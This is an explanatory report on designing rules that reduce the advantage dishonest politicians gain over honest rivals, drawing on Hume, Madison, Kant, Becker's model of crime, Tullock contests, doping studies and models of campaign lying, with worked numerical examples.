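# Making vice pay less in politics, and the handicap of honest competitors

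## The problem of designing rules for politicians who may not be honest

In this report, vice means gaining political advantage or private profit by deceiving, by selling the powers of office, or by breaking the rules or norms of fair competition. For example, a candidate can lie about an opponent, a minister can trade public contracts for campaign money, and a governing party can rewrite the election rules in its own favour. Politicians who refuse to do such things, or who do them only with a bad conscience, compete at a handicap. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long asked how rules could reduce that handicap without relying on politicians to become better people.

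Niccolò Machiavelli gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Prince*, the handbook for rulers he wrote around 1513. In chapter 15 he argued that someone who insists on being good in every respect "must come to ruin among so many who are not good". He concluded that a prince who wants to keep his state has to learn how not to be good, and to use that skill or not as the situation requires. He still wanted the prince to avoid any vice infamous enough to lose him his state, and the other vices too if he could, but he thought some apparent virtues would ruin whoever practised them.

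Machiavelli's advice is for the individual politician. Whether a decent person may follow it is the moral problem of "dirty hands", which needs separate treatment. But he warns that good people come to ruin because they are among so many who are not good, so the same good person might survive if the others found vice less worthwhile. Making it so is a job for whoever writes the rules, and three eighteenth-century writers took it up.

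### Knaves, ambitious men and devils

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a maxim that he credited to earlier political writers: whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no aim except his private interest. The rules should then work through that interest, so that even greedy and ambitious men end up serving the public. Hume admitted that the maxim is "false in fact", and he gave two reasons for keeping it in politics anyway. Concern for honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the party. And an assembly decides by majority, so once self-interest sways most of the members, the whole body acts as if it contained nobody honest. (Later writers dispute whether designing for knaves is wise, partly because it may change how non-knaves behave.)

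James Madison applied the maxim to the design of government in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed United States Constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He argued that the people who run each branch should have both the legal powers and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their appointments and pay. Rival interests would then make up for "the defect of better motives". Madison saw these devices as a supplement to the main control on government, the voters. They protect the branches from one another, but do much less for an honest candidate running against a dishonest one, because ambition can motivate a rival to tell lies as much as to expose them.

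The German philosopher Immanuel Kant stated the problem in its most extreme form. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that people can solve the problem of organising a state "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". His devils are rational beings who all need general laws to survive, but each secretly wants an exemption. The task is to set their private intentions against each other so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. Such a constitution requires people to be good citizens even if they are not good people. The devils must be intelligent because one who cannot foresee a penalty will not respond to it. Kant's standard allows no visible vice at all, and no actual constitution has come close to meeting it.

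### Payoffs, equilibrium and two kinds of honesty

Economists have since developed a vocabulary for this way of thinking, and an invented example illustrates most of it. Two candidates are level in the polls, and each values the seat at $1 million. A false accusation raises the liar's chance of winning by five percentage points and lowers the target's by the same amount, so it is worth $50,000 to the liar. A regulator catches one liar in ten and fines that liar $200,000. The *expected penalty*, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, is therefore $20,000. The *payoff to vice* is the liar's gain minus expected penalties and any other costs, here $30,000.

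If both candidates tell the truth, either one can gain $30,000 by switching to lies. If both lie, the accusations cancel out, each still wins half the time, and each expects to pay $20,000 in fines. Both would be better off if neither lied, but a candidate who stopped alone would save $20,000 and lose $50,000, so neither stops. In an *equilibrium*, nobody gains by changing only their own choice, and mutual lying is the only equilibrium in this contest. If the fine rises to $600,000, the expected penalty becomes $60,000, which is more than the lie is worth, and mutual honesty becomes the only equilibrium.

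Fines between those two amounts do not help the honest candidate. A $200,000 fine cuts the liar's payoff from $50,000 to $30,000, which is not enough to stop the lying, so an honest opponent still wins only 45% of the time. The fine goes to the treasury and does not restore the five percentage points she lost. A penalty of this sort helps her only if it is large enough to change what her rival does.

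Some honest people will not lie, whatever they stand to gain. Others feel guilt, or shame before their family, when they lie, and they weigh that against everything else. Suppose a candidate would find lying as bad as losing $40,000. She stays honest in the contest above, where lying pays $30,000. If the seat were worth twice as much, lying would pay $80,000, and she would lie. A fine would add to the deterrent effect of her conscience, so a modest one may be enough to keep her honest even then. People who never lie don't need a fine to keep them honest, so rules can help them only by reducing what their rivals gain from lying or how often they try it.

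*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. Kant's puzzle about the devils is close to a textbook statement of this problem. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, explained the basic constraint, which economists call incentive compatibility. A designer cannot presume that people will do what an institution requires of them, because their behaviour depends on both the rules and their motives. Kornhauser also distinguished the ideal constitution from the best one for a particular country as it stands. The second has to be acceptable to people with their present motives. The United States, for example, got a two-chamber legislature partly because the small states and the slave states each had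 an interest in a chamber that ignored population. Rules against political vice face the same difficulty, since politicians who profit from vice often get to vote on them.

Two kinds of hidden information make the designer's job harder. *Moral hazard* is the risk that an official will misbehave in office because their conduct is hard to observe. *Adverse selection* is the risk that the office attracts or admits worse people because nobody can observe their character beforehand. The economist Robert Klitgaard, writing for the IMF in 2000, listed choosing officials for their honesty as one measure against corruption, and penalties, rewards and information-gathering as others. Selection affects who holds office, while penalties and audits affect what that person does there. The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Stiff penalties might scare off crooks, but they might also scare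 off careful, honest people if investigators make mistakes.

### Why the best amount of vice is above zero

It is tempting to say that the right amount of corruption or lying in politics is none. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), gave the standard reason for rejecting that answer. He asked how many offences a society should permit, and wrote the total loss from crime as

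L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b · p · f · O

O is the number of offences and D the net damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the probability that an offence ends in conviction, and f the punishment, expressed in money. The last term is the cost of the punishments. Its coefficient b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, because taxpayers have to pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. Raising p or f lowers O, and with it the damage, but a higher p takes more police and court time. Becker noted that a state concerned only with deterrence could cut offences almost at will by pushing p close to one and setting f above the offender's gain. Doing so would cost too much, since the loss is smallest where one more step of enforcement costs as much as it saves.

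Becker defines net damage as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender, so a bribe-taker's enjoyment of the bribe counts as a benefit. A reader who finds this absurd can leave the gain out. This raises the damage figure and justifies more enforcement, but the conclusion still holds as long as preventing the last few offences would cost more than the harm they do.

In a hypothetical city, officials rig 100 contracts a year, and each one costs the public $50,000. An audit team costs $400,000 a year, so adding one saves money only if it prevents more than eight rigged contracts. Each new team finds less than the one before, because the earlier teams have already dealt with the easy cases, so the city should stop adding teams when the next one would not pass that threshold.

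| Audit teams | Rigged contracts left | Harm prevented by the latest team | Cost of the latest team | Remaining harm plus total audit cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | – | – | $5.00m |
| 1 | 60 | $2.00m | $0.40m | $3.40m |
| 2 | 40 | $1.00m | $0.40m | $2.80m |
| 3 | 30 | $0.50m | $0.40m | $2.70m |
| 4 | 25 | $0.25m | $0.40m | $2.85m |
| 5 | 23 | $0.10m | $0.40m | $3.15m |

The city should hire three teams and accept 30 rigged contracts. A fourth team would prevent five of those, but it would cost $150,000 more than it saved.

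Klitgaard applied this way of thinking to public corruption. In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), a book for officials in developing countries, he treated corruption as a matter of degree and compared it to illness, which people can reduce but never abolish. A post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, *The Guiding Principle for Anticorruption Policy Should Be Cost-Effectiveness, Not "Zero Tolerance"*, states the stopping rule explicitly. Its example is a Canadian investigation of senators' expenses, begun in 2015, that cost about $23 million, uncovered less than $1 million of misspending and led to no convictions. These figures are weaker evidence against the investigation than they seem, because they leave out most of the benefit, which is deterring later senators from making improper claims, and because nobody knew at the start how little the investigators would find. Still, deterrence would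 have to be worth about $22 million to close the gap.

Guilherme Lichand, in *Corruption vs. Pollution*, makes the same argument by analogy: the best level of pollution is the one at which avoiding another unit costs society as much as putting up with it. The analogy is useful but limited, because vice can help a politician take over the police, the courts and the election commission, whereas smoke does not help a factory owner take over the environmental agency. Vice can also drive honest competitors out of public life. A schedule that counts only stolen money leaves out both effects. If they doubled the harm of each rigged contract to $100,000, the fourth audit team would prevent $500,000 of harm and be worth hiring, but the fifth still would not be. Harm may also rise faster than the number of offences. Klitgaard, in a 1998 IMF article, judged that most systems can stand some corruption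 but are crippled once it becomes the norm. So the case for tolerating the last few offences does not apply to a country where officials sell most decisions.

Hume had a different reason for tolerating some vice, which was that one vice can hold another in check. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money, so it could have cut off the Crown's funds and taken over the whole government. He thought it held back because individual members wanted the well-paid offices the Crown could give them. He considered some influence of this kind inseparable from the British constitution, though he objected to private bribery. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, draw the general warning that removing some of the knavery in a system can make matters worse by weakening the checks on the rest. One eighteenth-century parliament is weak evidence for a general law, but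 it does give reformers a reason to find out whom a practice restrains before they abolish it.

### Less vice, a smaller advantage, less harm

A reform can aim to reduce the number of corrupt or deceitful acts, the advantage that vice gives over honest competitors, or the harm that the remaining vice does to the public. These aims are different, though reformers often talk as if they were the same. Suppose that two candidates for mayor each raise $100,000 legally. One of them also takes 20 illegal gifts of $10,000 and, if he wins, repays each donor with an overpriced contract that costs the city an extra $30,000. The city considers three reforms.

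| Situation | Illegal gifts | Spending, dishonest to honest | Cost of overpriced contracts if he wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reform | 20 | 3 to 1 | $600,000 |
| Auditors hunt for gifts; he switches to 4 gifts of $60,000, each repaid with $250,000 | 4 | 3.4 to 1 | $1,000,000 |
| The city grants each candidate $400,000 | 20 | 1.4 to 1 | $600,000 |
| A price check limits overpricing to $15,000 a contract | 20 | 3 to 1 | $300,000 |

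The audits cut the number of illegal gifts by four fifths, a figure a mayor could campaign on, but they leave the honest candidate further behind. The city also stands to lose more, because a few large donors who run a greater risk want a greater reward. The grants don't reduce illegal gifts, and the dishonest candidate still has $200,000 more to spend, but he now outspends his opponent by 40% instead of spending three times as much. The grants cost $800,000, more than the overpriced contracts do, so only the value of a fair contest could justify them. The price check halves the damage but doesn't help the honest candidate, because donors still make a profit of $5,000 each and keep giving.

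Measured bribery can also be a poor guide to the harm corruption does. The economist Pranab Bardhan (1997) pointed out that less bribe money may change hands in a more corrupt country than in a less corrupt one, because rampant corruption has prevented business that people would have paid bribes on. A fall in bribery could therefore be a bad sign. *The hidden impact of corruption* presents an extreme case, a model in which nobody pays a bribe. An employer who fears that an inspector and the person under inspection will collude has to give up some otherwise useful contracts to prevent it. This eliminates bribery, but the people involved are still worse off than they would be if nobody could be bribed.

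## Working out what honesty costs in a contest

The mayoral example measured an honest candidate's disadvantage by how far her rival outspends her. It didn't show how often she will lose or how large a penalty would protect her. Economists study these questions with the theory of *contests*, in which rivals spend effort or money to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get it back, even if they lose. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying for government favours. In a Tullock contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals their share of the total effective effort.

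### The handicap in numbers

Two equally able candidates compete for a seat worth V to each of them. He uses a form of vice that makes every dollar he spends *a* times as effective, and she does not. Vice costs him *k*, which covers the expected penalty, the trouble of hiding what he does and any guilt he feels. If he spends x and she spends y, he wins with probability

ax / (ax + y)

His expected payoff is V times this probability, minus x and minus k. He does best to keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to his expected winnings, which happens when Vay/(ax + y)² = 1. For her the condition is Vax/(ax + y)² = 1. Both can hold only if x = y, and substituting gives

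x = y = Va / (1 + a)²

So they spend the same amount, and he wins with probability a/(1 + a). She could spend more to catch up, but each extra dollar would bring her less than a dollar in expected winnings.

Suppose the seat is worth $900,000 and vice doubles the effect of effort. In units of $100,000, V = 9 and a = 2. If he uses vice and she doesn't, each spends 2. He wins two times in three, for an expected payoff of 6 − 2 − k = 4 − k, and she gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both are honest, each wins half the time and spends 2.25, for an expected payoff of 2.25. If both use vice, the effects cancel out and each gets 2.25 − k.

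| Candidate's expected payoff | Rival is honest | Rival uses vice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate is honest | 2.25 | 1 |
| Candidate uses vice | 4 − k | 2.25 − k |

His vice lowers her payoff from 2.25 to 1, but her own honesty deprives her only of what she would gain by copying him, which is 1.25 − k. If k is 0.5, copying him would raise her payoff from 1 to 1.75, so she gives up 0.75 by staying honest. If k is 1.5, copying him would lower her payoff to 0.75. She still loses two elections in three, but even a candidate with no conscience would do best to stay honest in her position.

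She may also decide not to run. If standing for office means giving up salary and privacy worth 1.5 to her, she would enter a contest against an honest rival but stay out of this one. In *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, Bagg and Tranvik argue that when theories of campaign ethics demand strict honesty where nobody enforces it, ethical candidates who follow them have to quit or lose.

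### How costly vice has to be

A candidate who switches to vice gains 1.75 − k if his rival is honest and 1.25 − k if his rival already uses vice. In both cases his chance of winning rises by a sixth, which is worth 1.5. If his rival is honest, switching also saves him 0.25, because candidates spend less in a lopsided contest. If his rival already uses vice, switching makes the contest even, so he has to spend 0.25 more.

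When k is below 1.25, vice is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does, and two unbound candidates will both use it. When k is above 1.75, honesty is best whatever the rival does. Between those values vice pays against an honest rival but not against another user, so each candidate wants to do the opposite of the other. One possible equilibrium is that one of them uses vice and the other abstains, though neither has a conscience. In the symmetric equilibrium each uses vice with some probability q, which has to leave the other indifferent:

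q(1.25 − k) + (1 − q)(1.75 − k) = 0, so q = (1.75 − k) / 0.5

At k = 1.5, each candidate uses vice half the time and expects a payoff of 1.625. If everyone knows that one candidate is incorruptible, her rival uses vice every time and she gets only 1.

Like the $200,000 fine for false accusations, a penalty below a threshold changes nobody's conduct. If a regulator raises k from 0 to 1, two unbound candidates keep using vice, and each ends up with 1.25 instead of 2.25. The honest candidate is harder to help. Because her rival faces an honest opponent, he keeps using vice until k reaches the upper threshold of 1.75, and until then she wins one election in three. A regulator who watches contests between two unbound candidates would see vice begin to fall once k passed 1.25, and might conclude that the rule was working before it had helped any honest candidate.

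Both thresholds rise with the effectiveness of vice. They also rise in proportion to V, so a seat worth twice as much needs a penalty twice as large. With V = 9 they are as follows.

| Effectiveness of vice (a) | Honest candidate's chance against a user | Her payoff | k that deters vice against another user | k that deters vice against an honest rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 45% | 1.86 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
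| 1.5 | 40% | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.56 | 1.69 | 2.81 |

These results depend on each candidate seeing whether the other uses vice before deciding how much to spend. This assumption is plausible for attack advertisements but much less so for bribes. It matters mainly between the two thresholds, because a candidate does not need to observe an opponent who is sure to use vice or sure to abstain.

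### A laboratory test

*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) reports a contest of this kind with 248 people at the University of Adelaide. Cheating doubled the effect of effort, as in the example above. Each contestant had a partner, the "manager", who made no effort but took a third of whatever the team won. Both members chose whether their team should cheat, and the computer picked one of the two choices at random. The contestants then learned which teams had cheated and chose how much effort to make. The prize was 90 units, a cheating team had a one in four chance of being caught, and the same two teams met for 20 rounds.

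In the sessions where only the contestant paid the fine, its size hardly affected how often participants cheated. They chose to cheat 62.4% of the time with a fine of 55 and 61.0% of the time with a fine of 65. The theory predicts no difference because the expected fines, 13.75 and 16.25, both exceed the upper threshold, which is about 11.7 when the contestant's share of the prize is 60.

The theory also implies that contestants should never have cheated at either fine, but they chose to 44.6% and 41.7% of the time. Wu and Bayer later ran sessions with a fine of 40, an expected fine of 10, which lies between the thresholds. Contestants chose to cheat 34% of the time, less often than under the heavier fines. So the experiment supports the claim that changing the penalty may have no effect, but it gives little reason to expect people to stop cheating as soon as the penalty crosses the calculated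 threshold. Some of the cheating may have been retaliation, since the same teams kept meeting. Contestants also overspent, averaging 16.5 to 18.9 when the best amounts were 13.3 to 15.

The managers, who paid nothing when a team was caught, chose to cheat about 80% of the time. A party, a donor or a campaign consultant is often in a similar position. When Wu and Bayer made managers pay a third of the fine, cheating under the high fine fell from 61.0% to 53.0%, though the statistical evidence for this effect is weak. Under the low fine it stayed at 62%, although the model had predicted an increase because contestants would have less to fear and managers would still have too little to fear.

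### Doping, and why half-measures can backfire

The candidates so far have been equally able. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, studied two athletes of unequal talent who decide in secret whether to take drugs before a race. He held effort fixed, arguing that athletes always try their hardest in an important contest. He showed that doping is a prisoner's dilemma, as earlier writers had treated it, only when the athletes have equal prospects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each athlete does better by doping, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

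In an example built on Berentsen's model, the favourite wins 80% of races when both athletes are clean or both dope, and an athlete who dopes alone always wins. For each athlete, the risk and expected penalties of doping are equivalent to losing 45% of the prize. The underdog has a lot to gain by doping against a clean favourite, while the favourite dopes mostly to protect his lead. In equilibrium the favourite dopes 58% of the time and the underdog 42%, yet the favourite wins only 73% of races. Both are worse off than if drugs did not exist, and Berentsen proved that in his model the opportunity to dope never leaves either athlete better off.

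If the authorities now raise the cost of doping to 60% of the prize, the favourite cuts back to doping 33% of the time, but the underdog increases to 67% because he is now more likely to meet a clean opponent. The favourite wins only 47% of the races. Nobody dopes once the cost passes 80% of the prize, but before it gets that high, a tougher rule makes the better athlete win less often. Berentsen found the same pattern for fines under International Olympic Committee rules. Those rules give the underdog another reason to dope, since he may win if the testers disqualify the favourite.

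Mohan and Hazari (2016), in *Cheating in Contests*, found that tighter anti-doping rules can increase doping in a Tullock contest if drugs and legal effort are substitutes. In *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, the leader has more reason to cheat than the trailing player when audits are rare, and less when they are frequent. A regulator who inspects more often should therefore expect a change in who typically cheats as well as in the number of offences.

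Gilpatric (2011), in *Cheating in contests*, found that inspectors deter more cheating when they audit both contestants or neither than when they decide independently whether to audit each one. One reason is that with independent audits, a cheat can win because the inspectors caught only the other cheat.

Sport can give a disqualified winner's medal to the runner-up, a remedy that politics rarely uses. Suppose investigators catch one user of vice in four and give the seat to the honest opponent. In the contest with V = 9 and a = 2, the user of vice still wins the count two times in three but keeps the seat only half the time, so his honest opponent is back to an even chance. Vice stops being worthwhile against her once its other costs to him exceed 0.75, compared with 1.75 if he could keep the seat. Unlike a fine, this penalty helps her even when it fails to deter him. But it would also give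 power to someone the voters rejected, possibly after a mistaken verdict, so a designer might accept it for a race but not for a government.

### Sabotage and the size of the prize

Cheating usually improves one's own performance, whereas sabotage damages somebody else's. In a two-person Tullock contest, the distinction doesn't affect the odds of winning, since halving the effect of her effort changes them exactly as much as doubling the effect of his. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear analysed sabotage among employees whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues. His remedy was to narrow the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's. In the contest above, halving the value of the seat to 4.5 lowers the upper threshold from 1.75 to about 0.88, so a penalty of 1, previously useless, would now work.

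Smaller prizes also reduce honest effort, so two honest candidates would each spend 1.125 instead of 2.25. That would be a serious loss for an employer, but part of what politicians spend on beating each other has no value to the public. In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out that discouraging effort can be a gain where the effort is itself wasteful. Cutting the private profit a governor can make from public contracts is therefore a more attractive way to shrink the prize than cutting the governor's power to do useful things.

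There is some evidence that candidates campaign more negatively when the office is worth more. Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024), in *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, studied about 5.2 million television advertisements from elections for US state governor between 2010 and 2020. A rise in the world oil price makes the governorship more valuable in a state with large oil reserves, and has little to do with who is running there. They found that a one standard deviation increase in this windfall made campaigns about 10% more negative. The effect was strongest in close races and in corrupt environments, which suggests that private gain was part of the attraction. However, they counted an advertisement as negative if it attacked the opponent, whether or not the attack was true. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that exposing a rival's lies also counts as sabotage in the economist's sense, and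 voters benefit from it.

In contests with three or more competitors, people usually sabotage the strongest rival, because damaging a weak one barely improves their own chances. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the leader suffers the most sabotage in three-person laboratory contests, and that higher-ranked fighters face more illegal obstruction in world championship judo. In some models, the most able competitors expect this and don't enter.

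The same survey describes British handicap races, in which the better horses carry extra weight. The weights make the races closer, but jockeys interfere with each other more. The public campaign grants in the mayoral example carry a similar risk, since a closer race may give the dishonest candidate more reason to cheat.

### When honesty is no handicap

The handicap exists only if vice works. If a = 1, a user of vice wins half the time and pays k for nothing. Bagg and Tranvik concede that nobody can definitively prove that dishonest campaign tactics are effective, though most candidates seem to believe it. Conduct depends on that belief, while the honest candidate's chances depend on the truth. If her rivals overrate lying, there could be a great deal of it without much harm to her prospects. (How much lying actually moves votes is a matter for experiments.)

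An audience that recognises the tactic can also remove the advantage. Suppose a lie doubles the effect of a message on voters who believe it, while voters who see through it ignore the liar altogether. If half the voters see through it, the lie has the same average effect as an honest message. If two thirds do, a falls to 2/3 and the liar wins only 40% of the time, even without a penalty.

Honesty can also bring advantages, such as volunteers, endorsements or donors who want a partner they can trust. If a reputation for honesty makes her effort 1.5 times as effective, his advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.33. She then wins 43% of the time, and the k needed to deter him falls from 1.75 to about 0.69. If it makes her effort three times as effective, she wins 60% of the time.

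This happens only if the reputation goes to people who deserve it. *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2020) cites research finding that voters value honesty and trustworthiness in candidates, but also notes that dishonest candidates imitate honest ones during campaigns. If voters are equally impressed by both, the two reputations cancel out and the full handicap returns. So a rule that helps voters tell the two apart can partly substitute for a heavier fine.

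### Estimating the two numbers

In the model, the odds that a user of vice beats an honest rival equal *a* multiplied by the ratio of their spending. If users spent twice as much as their honest rivals and won 75% of the time, the odds were 3 to 1 and *a* was 1.5. Estimating *a* this way from real elections is risky because candidates don't take up vice at random. Vice looks more effective than it is when powerful incumbents who would have won anyway use it, and less effective when desperate candidates who were going to lose use it. A better test would show randomly chosen voters either a false message or a truthful one that costs the same, and compare how many votes each wins per dollar. For bribery and illegal funding, where no such experiment is possible, a designer could compare elections before and after inspectors arrive in places picked by lottery.

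Little existing evidence shows how much honesty handicaps a competitor. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport, since people rarely record it. Advertising data like those of Lagziel and colleagues show how often candidates use a tactic and what makes them use it more, but not how many votes it wins.

The largest part of k is usually the expected penalty. The law sets the size of the penalty, but the probability of punishment is the share of offenders who are punished, which is hard to calculate because most offenders are unknown. Intensive audits of a random sample can provide an estimate of how many there are. The designer should then add legal fees, damage to the offender's later career and the cost of concealment. Votes lost through exposure already lower a, so they should not be counted in k as well. Guilt should count for very little, because the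 honest candidate needs protection from the least scrupulous opponent she is likely to meet, who would probably feel little of it.

Politicians' behaviour provides a check on these estimates. If they regularly use a tactic against honest rivals, they must believe that k is below the upper threshold, whatever the official penalties are. If they use it against honest rivals but seldom against rivals who also use it, k is probably between the two thresholds.

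Neither number will be precise, so the designer should check what happens if the estimate is wrong. With V = 9, a designer who thinks that a is 1.5 might set penalties that bring k to 1.2, well above the 0.99 required. If a is really 2, the upper threshold is 1.75, so k is too low and the honest candidate will still lose two elections in three.

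## How much lying helps candidates win

The effectiveness of lying, *a* in the contest model, depends on how many voters believe the lie. Economists have studied how much voters' suspicion protects honest candidates from rivals who lie about their own plans or character. The models below do not cover lies about an opponent, which work differently.

### Why suspicion limits the liar

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, and Simon Wilkie published a model of campaign lies in 2007. Each candidate has a policy they would carry out in office, but voters can't see it and can't hold the winner to a promise. Some candidates don't mind lying about their intentions. The others dislike lying, and dislike bigger lies more, so they may tell small lies but not large ones. Voters hear both candidates' promises, allow for the chance that each is lying, and choose the candidate whose actual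 policy they expect to like better.

A liar can promise everything an honest candidate can, and more. His obvious choice is the policy that the median voter wants. This voter has equal numbers of voters on either side, so on a single issue whoever wins that person's vote usually wins the election. But suppose every liar makes this promise, and four out of five candidates who make it are liars. Suppose also that the liars' real policies are on average four steps away from the median voter's favourite, while the honest candidates mean exactly what they say. The median voter should then expect a candidate who promises the favourite to end up 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 steps away from it. A candidate who promises something two steps away, and whom voters believe, is a better choice.

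Liars respond by making some off-centre promises themselves. Those promises become less believable and the central ones more so, until the median voter is indifferent between them. A liar can then only tie with an honest candidate whose views are moderately unpopular. He still beats an honest candidate who is five steps from the centre, because voters would rather gamble on him than get what she promises. So liars are favoured in the model, but honest candidates win a significant share of elections.

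"There's a natural limit to the effectiveness of lying," Callander told Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, an article for Stanford's business school. If all the candidates are liars, he said, someone can stand out by being a little more extreme and a little more honest. In the model, politicians who lie still win more often than others, though their advantage is smaller than their freedom to say anything would suggest. A caption in the article overstates this limit by claiming that they win less often.

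The limit also depends on voters knowing roughly how common lying is. If they think that only one in five of the candidates promising the favourite policy is lying, they expect a policy 0.8 steps away, and the liar easily beats the honest candidate two steps away. Too much suspicion also harms the honest candidates who want what the median voter wants.

### An unpopular promise as a sign of character

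The economists Kartik and McAfee (2007), in *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition*, started from different assumptions. In their main model, the winner has to carry out the announced platform. Some candidates have "character" and always announce the policy they believe in. The rest say whatever gives them the best chance of winning. Voters care about the platform, but they also value character for its own sake, perhaps because a politician who has it will resist special interests when nobody is watching. They can't observe character directly, so they have to infer it from the platform, using Bayes' rule:

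Pr(character | x) = b · f(x) / [b · f(x) + (1 − b) · g(x)]

Here b is the share of candidates with character, f(x) is how often those candidates announce platform x, and g(x) is how often the others do.

In a small example of the inference, 50 of 100 possible candidates have character and the other 50 are opportunists. Of those with character, 20 sincerely favour a popular policy and 30 an unpopular one. The median voter gives a candidate five points for promising the popular policy, plus 12 points times the probability that the candidate has character.

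| | Popular promise | Unpopular promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates with character | 20 | 30 |
| Opportunists, if all of them make the popular promise | 50 | 0 |
| Probability of character | 20/70 = 29% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Voter's score | 5 + 3.4 = 8.4 | 12 |
| Opportunists in equilibrium | 40 | 10 |
| Probability of character | 20/60 = 33% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Voter's score | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 |

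If all the opportunists take the popular side, they lose to anyone who takes the unpopular side. Some of them therefore switch, and they stop after ten have switched, because both promises then earn nine points. Every election is then a tie, and the opportunists have no advantage.

Now suppose the voter gives only six points for character. An honest candidate with the unpopular view scores six, while the popular promise earns 5 + 6 × 29% = 6.7, even though every opportunist makes it. An honest candidate who meets an opportunist ties if she holds the popular view, which is 40% of the time, and otherwise loses. She wins half of the ties, or one such contest in five. If both candidates spend the same amount, those odds correspond to *a* = 4 in the contest model, compared with *a* = 1 when character was worth 12 points. The difference comes entirely from the voters' priorities, since the candidates'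 opinions and scruples are the same in both cases.

Kartik and McAfee allowed for a continuous range of platforms and found the same balance. Opportunists spread their platforms around the centre so that the median voter gets equal value from each one. Candidates with extreme platforms lose, even though voters are certain they are sincere. Opportunists therefore win at least as often as candidates with character, and any advantage they have arises because some honest candidates hold views too far from the median voter's to win.

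Candidates don't become more honest when voters give more weight to character. In the example, the added weight led ten opportunists to fake an unpopular conviction. Kartik and McAfee showed that as the weight grows without limit, opportunists come to copy the whole range of positions that sincere candidates take, so voters can't tell from a platform who is sincere. A voter who admires a politician for "telling it like it is" may be admiring an opportunist.

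In the equilibrium above, the honest candidate who agrees with the majority scores only nine points, because two thirds of the candidates who make the same promise are opportunists. If voters could verify her character, she would score 17 and beat everyone except another proven moderate. She would therefore gain a lot from evidence of sincerity that opportunists could not copy, but her platform cannot provide it.

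Kartik and McAfee offered some real cases that fit the theory. At a 1999 Republican primary debate in Iowa, John McCain said he would tell the audience things it did not want to hear, then attacked the ethanol subsidies that were popular there. He did not win the nomination. The Flemish Liberal Party in Belgium once promised to adopt whatever policy a public poll favoured, and lost badly to a less centrist party. In 1999 it dropped the poll, ran on a less centrist platform and won. Kartik and McAfee presented character as only one part of that reversal, and a party's fortunes can change for many reasons over several years.

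### Which assumptions matter

In both models, the most popular promise is also the most suspect, but the models treat honest candidates differently. Kartik and McAfee's candidates with character never adjust their platform, even to win votes. Callander and Wilkie's reluctant liars will stretch the truth if the gain is large enough, so unscrupulous rivals can change what they say. Because Kartik and McAfee's honest candidates make no strategic choices, their model has exactly one equilibrium, whereas Callander and Wilkie had to restrict what voters may conclude from a surprising announcement.

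They also differ about what the liar is hiding. Callander and Wilkie's voters care only about policy, and value honesty because it lets them predict what a candidate will do. This model seems to better describe a vague promise that nobody can enforce, such as a plan to grow the economy. Kartik and McAfee's opportunist keeps his promise on the visible issue and deceives voters about how he will behave where they can't see him. That model fits a pledge to vote for a particular bill, which journalists can easily check.

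Kartik and McAfee extend their model to let the value of character vary from voter to voter. Voters who dislike a candidate's platform may then hope that he lacks character and doesn't mean what he promises.

### Exaggeration when nobody gains by it

In both models, unscrupulous candidates lie because it helps them win. *Elections, Ability, and Candidate Honesty* (Woon and Kanthak, 2016) describes laboratory elections with 120 participants, who first spent four minutes unscrambling five-letter words and solved 15.6 on average. Each then ran against one other person and chose one of four messages: their true score, the score plus three, the score plus six, or a statement that they had solved "a lot". Voters had no other information and no way to check. Everyone earned 50 cents for each word the winner solved in a second round of puzzles, plus 25 cents for each word they solved themselves.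 Winning brought no private reward, so everyone had the same interest in electing the best solver.

Only 46% of the candidates told the truth. Another 46% exaggerated, and 8% chose the vague message. When the winner received a bonus of $2.50, 80% exaggerated and 17% told the truth. The bonus was worth as much to the winner as five extra words from a better representative, so a slightly worse candidate could profit by misleading everyone. In another version, all five members of the winner's group received the bonus. Woon and Kanthak had guessed that people would lie more readily for others than for themselves, but exaggeration was less common there, at 61%. (The regressions found no clear difference between the two kinds of bonus.)

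Candidates can have a reason to exaggerate even without a bonus. If a candidate thinks she is better than her opponent and suspects that he will inflate his score, she can serve the voters by inflating hers. Suppose that Anna solved ten puzzles and Ben solved eight. If Anna reports ten and Ben adds three or six to his score, Ben wins and everyone earns less. If Anna claims 16, she wins whatever Ben does, which is the right result.

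If every candidate added six to the number they solved, voters could subtract six and still elect the best solver. But if one candidate honestly reported 16, voters would take it to mean ten and elect somebody who solved 12 and claimed 18. Suspicion can also hurt honest candidates in this way, even though voters guess correctly about most candidates.

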